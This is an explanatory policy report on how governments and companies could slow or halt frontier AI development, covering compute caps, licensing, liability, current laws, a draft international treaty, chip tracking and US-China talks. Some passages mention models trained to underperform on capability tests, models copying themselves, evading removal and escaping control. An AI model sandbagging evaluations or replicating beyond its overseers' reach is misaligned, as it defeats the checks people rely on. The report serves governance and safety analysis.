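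The main difficulty is measuring what a model can do. A company knows this exactly only after training, so a regulator who wanted to block a training run would have to rely on forecasts. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model a little more on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears. But two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement.

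OpenAI made two related proposals in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, that they would not cross until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a goal was a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. These limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a similar idea, that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in capability.

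Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, and it is lower for models that predict unseen text better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity on its internal code. The third column of this table converts those figures back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

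| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Any first limit would therefore be partly a guess.

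Companies' figures for prediction error per token are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total error of 800 on the same file. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, the models will score 0.80 and 1.00 per token. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters. But companies also use different test texts and training data, and a model trained mostly on code will predict code well without being more capable in general. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the test code is private. A government agency could solve part of the problem by testing every company's models on its own secret collection of new texts.

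Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart and OpenAI developed its reasoning models in that time. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness and wants to use other tests as well.

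Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without a way to check compliance or penalize violations, OpenAI's plan depends on competitors trusting one another. The companies may need a government's help even to make the agreement. Amodei warned in September that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

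### Limits on computing power

A cap on training compute, such as the one Aguirre proposed, would mostly slow pretraining, and better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models those developers build, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Legislators would still have to decide what to require of these companies.

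The AI Futures Project would instead regulate how companies divide up their computing power. In its main example, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that now uses half its computing power on capabilities would have to cut that by nine-tenths. In Cotra's simple model of research, the same staff with a tenth of the computing power for experiments would make discoveries at about a third of the old rate (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

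Publishing the results makes the safety share easier to enforce. Inspectors would not need to distinguish safety research from capability research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. Some companies would still do this, or would make useful discoveries by accident. The group assumes that this would have the same effect as another 5% of computing power, which would raise the rate of discovery in the example to a little under half.

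If the customers' share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, which the group thinks the United States could order with almost no preparation. Companies could prepare for a pause by generating training data in advance. Under a 70% rule, they could also have an outside firm run their models to produce training data and then buy that data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

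In the long run, the group prefers a rule that limits risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, for example, 1% a month. The group admits this is enormously high. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. But in an example it offers with great uncertainty, the group puts the risk at 75% if nobody slows down.

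| Design | When it slows progress most | What inspectors have to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | At once | Whether any training continues | Gives no guidance on how to resume |
| Shares of computing power | While models are less capable | What the chips are doing | Treats safe and dangerous work alike |
| Only older models in AI research | When AI does much of the research | Which tasks count as AI research | Exemptions are easy to exploit |
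| Limit on risk | When the danger is greatest | The chance of a catastrophe | Depends on opinion, so companies and officials can put pressure on assessors |

The group would start with the simple rules and move to a limit on risk once competent assessors exist. This order makes sense because the rules that target danger best are also the hardest to check.

### Licences, audits and evaluators

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains a model. Under Amodei's weaker proposal, a training run could go ahead unless the regulator objected. The difference matters most if the regulator has too few staff to review projects in time, because a company that needed a licence would have to wait, while a company under Amodei's rule could carry on. Licensing therefore slows every project it covers, including safe ones. In 2023 OpenAI supported inspections and audits of the most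 powerful systems but opposed licences for models below a high capability threshold.

Amodei would also require companies to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the compulsory tests. Such audits would delay a company by at most a few weeks unless the regulator could act on bad results. Companies might also write reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with Californian law but follows a separate policy.

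Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They can check whether the company trains and monitors its models as it claims. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. A waiting period or a division of computing power would be hard to enforce without them, though they would not slow development themselves.

Anthropic has given such access to six METR researchers since mid-October 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The researchers have less access than an employee, and the company can withdraw it at any time. A law could give evaluators a right to enter and to publish their conclusions. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing to protect trade secrets, because a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

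### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for damage it causes by failing to take reasonable care. It already exists in American law and needs no new regulator. *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball's 2025 proposal in Hyperdimensional, would rely on liability and compulsory disclosure, and would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let compliance with the regulations protect companies from lawsuits.

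This incentive is much weaker when a disaster would bankrupt the company. As a rough example, suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1.3 trillion, about the value of Anthropic after its first day of trading, cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is therefore only $13 billion, which gives it about an eighth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Courts also act after the damage, which is too late if people have lost control of a system.

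### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The Act does not explicitly let the Commission stop a training run, especially one outside the EU, but the risk of losing European customers could discourage a company from starting one.

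California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has one law that prohibits AI systems from providing psychotherapy and another that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The Illinois laws steer the use of AI but have almost no effect on frontier training.

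President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomes the accord but thinks a law is necessary because a single company that breaks its promise could endanger the public.

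Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) that the Commerce Department resorted to an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In July he proposed a bill that would require companies to report incidents and have a formal procedure for responding to them, with responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

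Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. The pause would be simpler to enforce than the ban, which would require a test that shows when a system is about to surpass people. The ban therefore has the same measurement problem as a capability threshold.

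| Law or proposal | Status | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not explicitly, but the Commission can remove a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| Illinois laws on therapy and employment | In force | No, they restrict uses |
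| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| Lieu's bill | Proposed | Possibly, after an incident |
| Amodei's principles | Proposed | Yes, if the regulator objects |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed | Yes |

The midterm elections made a federal law more likely, but probably not a strict one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

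Wiblin expects both parties to support smaller measures more easily, such as mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections. He also suggests a law requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before training more powerful ones. This could delay a training run, though supporters might see the law as a security measure rather than a way to slow AI.

### Capture, relocation and abuse

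In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which incumbents write rules that shut out newcomers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are suspicious of the industry.

But companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. After it leaked, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is for somebody to write the bill that Amodei's essay describes and ask Anthropic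 whether the company supports it.

Critics also expect strict rules to drive the work abroad. A rule that applied only to sites in the United States would be easy to avoid, because an American company could train its models in a foreign data centre. A rule that applied to the company wherever it trained its models would be harder to avoid, and so would conditions on selling the models, such as those the EU imposes.

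Neither would bind Chinese developers, and Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the export controls he wants would preserve the American lead and let companies be more careful. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so national rules could provide roughly that much extra time, which is useful but much less than some researchers think they need.

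The most serious objection is that a government could use vague safety standards to punish a company it dislikes or favour a friendly one. Brivael Le Pogam complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who could switch it off. The danger of abuse depends on the rule. A requirement to spend 70% of computing power on customers is the same for every company, so favouritism would be fairly easy to spot, but nobody can prove that an assessor who put the risk at 2% instead of 1% was biased.

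Because of this danger, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend only preparation for now in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, including more disclosure and more expertise in government. They warn that waiting is also risky, because a public backlash could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres. A government without a proper regulator can still act, as the Commerce Department did with its export law. If Congress set out this power in a statute, it could at least require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

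## An international halt and how the option could be lost

One country's rules can delay advanced AI only by about the length of that country's lead, because developers elsewhere can continue. A longer delay would need most of the world to take part. The most detailed plan for this is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) as 15 articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries stopped but let the rest of the world carry on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

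The draft is therefore meant for every country to join, but it puts the United States and China in charge. The two would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and appoint the head of a technical body that proposes and administers the detailed rules. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty now, but they want one to be ready in case that changes.

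### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the amount of computation they use:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show the technical body its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

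Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but computation is easier to define and measure. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. The gap leaves some margin for better algorithms. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident.

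The draft would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so a ban on using them could not be enforced. But the draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, to prevent anyone from making them much more capable. The technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even if they exceed the main limit.

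### Finding and watching the chips

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are.

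The table shows why the limit is so low. It uses the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, extended to 10²⁶ FLOP, and their timetable for registering clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
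| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

A group with 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, which is impractically slow. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips from its buildings and power supply. They may or may not find one with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The timetable, in which the smallest clusters take until the second year, also conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline.

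Police and inspectors would search sales records, monitor electricity use and interview technicians. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. If a government hid 10,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could accept chip inspections on a similar basis.

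Member countries could normally sell AI chips only to each other, which would give other countries a reason to join. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, even between members. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own chip factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether a declared data centre was running old models or training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing old models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. Chips that report reliably on their own use might take two to five years to develop. If inspectors could not verify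 what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Chip controls alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that efficiency improves 3- to 60-fold a year. Barnett also wrote the draft treaty with three other people.

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is 100 times the limit of 10²⁴. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a developer could train it within the limit after

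log(100) / log(r) years.

Replacing 100 with 10,000 in the same calculation shows when the model would need only 10²² FLOP, which someone could do in a week on 16 chips without permission.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Even at the slowest rate of progress, the limits would stop working within a decade, and the halt might have to last for several. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slowest rate.

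Restrictions on research could help even if they were imperfect. If they slowed progress on this scale to a tenth of its former rate, every period in the table would be ten times as long. A dangerous model would then come within the limit after 42 years at the slowest rate, or 11 at the fastest. The chip limits would also slow research, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs.

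The draft restricts four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. It does not restrict work on specific uses such as drug discovery or climate modelling. It cites an American legal precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovers it.

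To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps a few hundred matter most. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Officials would probably find a large secret team, but they could easily miss three people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

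### Inspection and enforcement

Each government would use its own satellites and spies to look for violations, and would promise not to obstruct the other side's. People who reported a hidden project could get asylum abroad. Any member could request a surprise inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year.

However, such an inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so under the current draft, China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still receive all the data the technical body collects. But the two countries need inspections because they don't trust each other, so the veto is a serious weakness.

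A country or group that tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions and travel bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had signed the treaty. They would have to announce their aims and stop once the threat was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

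Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in either country. Between those two countries, the treaty would depend mostly on both governments believing that superintelligence would endanger them whoever built it.

### How governments could lose the option

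Barnett asks whether governments could still impose such a halt if they later wanted one. He lists four groups of developments, 15 in all, that would make it harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each development.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners learn to deceive the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
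| Limits on training | None | Developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | None | None | A developer trains one or releases one; a model that can survive on its own gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; alliances shift or more countries lead in AI | None |

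The permanent losses all involve ideas or files that people can copy, while most of the reversible ones are political. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. Political reluctance therefore does the most damage by causing delay, during which better algorithms and copied files make a halt harder.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after being modified. Preventing such a model from being trained is much easier than containing it afterwards. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the trained model needs only a few to run, so inspectors would have to monitor every site that had that many.

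Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because its developer could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines. If a dangerous model escaped and could keep itself running, governments might consider shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett warns that even the pulses might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

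The world may already have passed this point by Barnett's definition, which includes models that greatly speed up AI research. The draft treaty lets people run existing models because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem capable of such a speed-up. But if METR is right that Anthropic's own AI caused most of the company's recent speed-up, a halt that began now would also have to control how people use the best existing models. Governments could probably still control this, because Anthropic has not published the weights of its most sensitive models, but they would need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

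Nobody can say exactly when the option of a halt disappears, so Barnett advises governments to prepare early. He recommends that they:

- find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips;
- keep chipmaking in a few countries;
- pay for research on ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- make developers report their models' abilities and any incidents, and protect employees who speak out;
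- exchange information with rival countries about data centres and AI progress.

He says these measures would impose "relatively small costs today", but he doesn't give a figure. They would certainly cost less than stopping the work of companies worth trillions of dollars, but chipmakers would lose some sales, and countries without chip factories would have to depend on those that have them. Barnett and the others who wrote the treaty work for an institute that wants a halt. Their list of dangers is useful even to people who disagree with them, but their judgment of how quickly time is running out should be checked independently.

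### Milder designs

Governments could build the **off switch** that Barnett and Scher propose and use it only if they decided to halt AI development. Even people who doubt that AI will escape control could support building it, because a government that can monitor large data centres can also enforce safety rules or keep powerful models from terrorists. But governments would have to use the switch before anyone trained a dangerous model, and Barnett thinks they may recognise the right moment only after it has passed.

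**Plan A**, from the AI Futures Project, would let AI continue to improve under supervision. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. *Introducing Plan A* describes joint regulation with China as essential to the plan. Like the draft treaty, the plan assumes that dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce chips, a point Buteau makes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

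In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says the economy could still double in size every year under this slowdown. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans would have paid work. The plan would therefore keep far more of AI's benefits than a halt would, but people might still lose influence once the economy stopped needing their labour.

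A reader of *AI 2040* objected in a comment that the plan does nothing to slow the search for more efficient algorithms. The objection is serious because the plan would have to last so long. If efficiency tripled every year from 2026 to 2040, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of nearly 5 million. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would then take a single H100 about six hours. Efficiency may not keep improving at that rate. Open research would help governments see new methods coming, but it would also make those methods available to everyone else.

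A **red line** is an agreement not to build or use AI in a particular way, however fast the rest of the field moves. The United States and China agreed to one in 2024 that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. As a first step towards their treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest another red line, a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

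A ban on autonomous replication is a harder case. Open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests when researchers gave them a suitable computer, so a ban on the ability to copy would come too late. A ban on releasing models that can also pay for their copies and evade removal would still be useful, because it would target an event that Barnett thinks governments could hardly ever reverse. It would also burden companies little, since they don't want to lose control of their products. But Barnett notes that some models might spread widely without being able to do much harm. And a model that never left its data centre could still help to build a dangerous successor. The ban would therefore remove one danger without limiting how capable AI becomes.

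Finally, countries could slow each other down without a treaty or much trust by **threatening sabotage**. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country close to a decisive advantage would hold back because it would expect its rivals to attack its data centres with computer viruses or even missiles.

Barnett and Scher doubt that this deterrent would be stable. AI projects would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see their progress or interfere with it. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI, which nearly everyone recommends, could therefore weaken the deterrent, as could any training method that doesn't need a large, visible site. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this approach and low under a coordinated halt. The draft treaty also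 relies on the threat of attack, but it defines the violation in advance and gives the accused a chance to explain.

### Objections to the draft treaty

**Secret state projects** are the most obvious problem. Scher and colleagues answer that a large project needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people, any of whom might talk. This argument is fairly convincing for a new data centre but less so for an existing military one. A country with nothing to hide may still refuse to let foreigners into its military sites, and its rivals could then not be sure it was complying. The draft would allow lighter checks at such sites, although some members may consider that unfair. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

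**A halt would give governments a great deal of power.** Scher and colleagues agree that officials could misuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its owners. The draft treaty would also concentrate power in two countries, because the American and Chinese governments could amend it on their own while other members could only suggest changes.

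The world would also lose **the benefits of better AI**. The authors accept this, along with the loss of the American lead and damage to financial markets. Their exemptions would preserve some medical and scientific uses, but probably not discoveries that depend on the most capable general models. The loss would be much greater if the halt lasted decades rather than five years.

The draft has no agreed conditions for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest some, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, wide agreement that the methods work, protection against misuse, and a single development project under worldwide supervision. They leave the details open because nobody knows how hard the problems are. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments that prepare for a long halt can always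 shorten it.

That last point is too optimistic, because ending the halt would require both the United States and China to agree, and either could refuse for fear that the other would win the race that followed. A halt could also end badly, because the draft treaty leaves most chips in place and a country that broke it might quickly catch up with the frontier. Destroying the chips and their factories could make catching up take a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspections.

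Some people propose keeping the halt short by having AI do the alignment research. One objection is that early systems may not be able to solve the problem. Another is that researchers could not safely rely on the work of systems they don't yet know how to align.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a halt. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as well as a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the announcement, which is almost identical but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

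Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims of the dialogue were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

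The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the result was a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is a red line of sorts, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out the draft treaty while he is president.

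Scher and colleagues imagine countries reaching their treaty in stages. The countries would first issue a joint declaration and share some information, then set up secure lines of communication, list data centres and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. By late November the two governments had agreed to set up a line of communication and exchange views on risks and benefits, but had announced no list of data centres, notice of training runs or limits on them. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

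Chips are still the main source of friction. On 16 November the American government announced that companies headquartered outside the United States would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The rule may help keep chips where governments can count them, as Barnett recommends, but it also makes it harder to reach the agreement with China that he considers essential.
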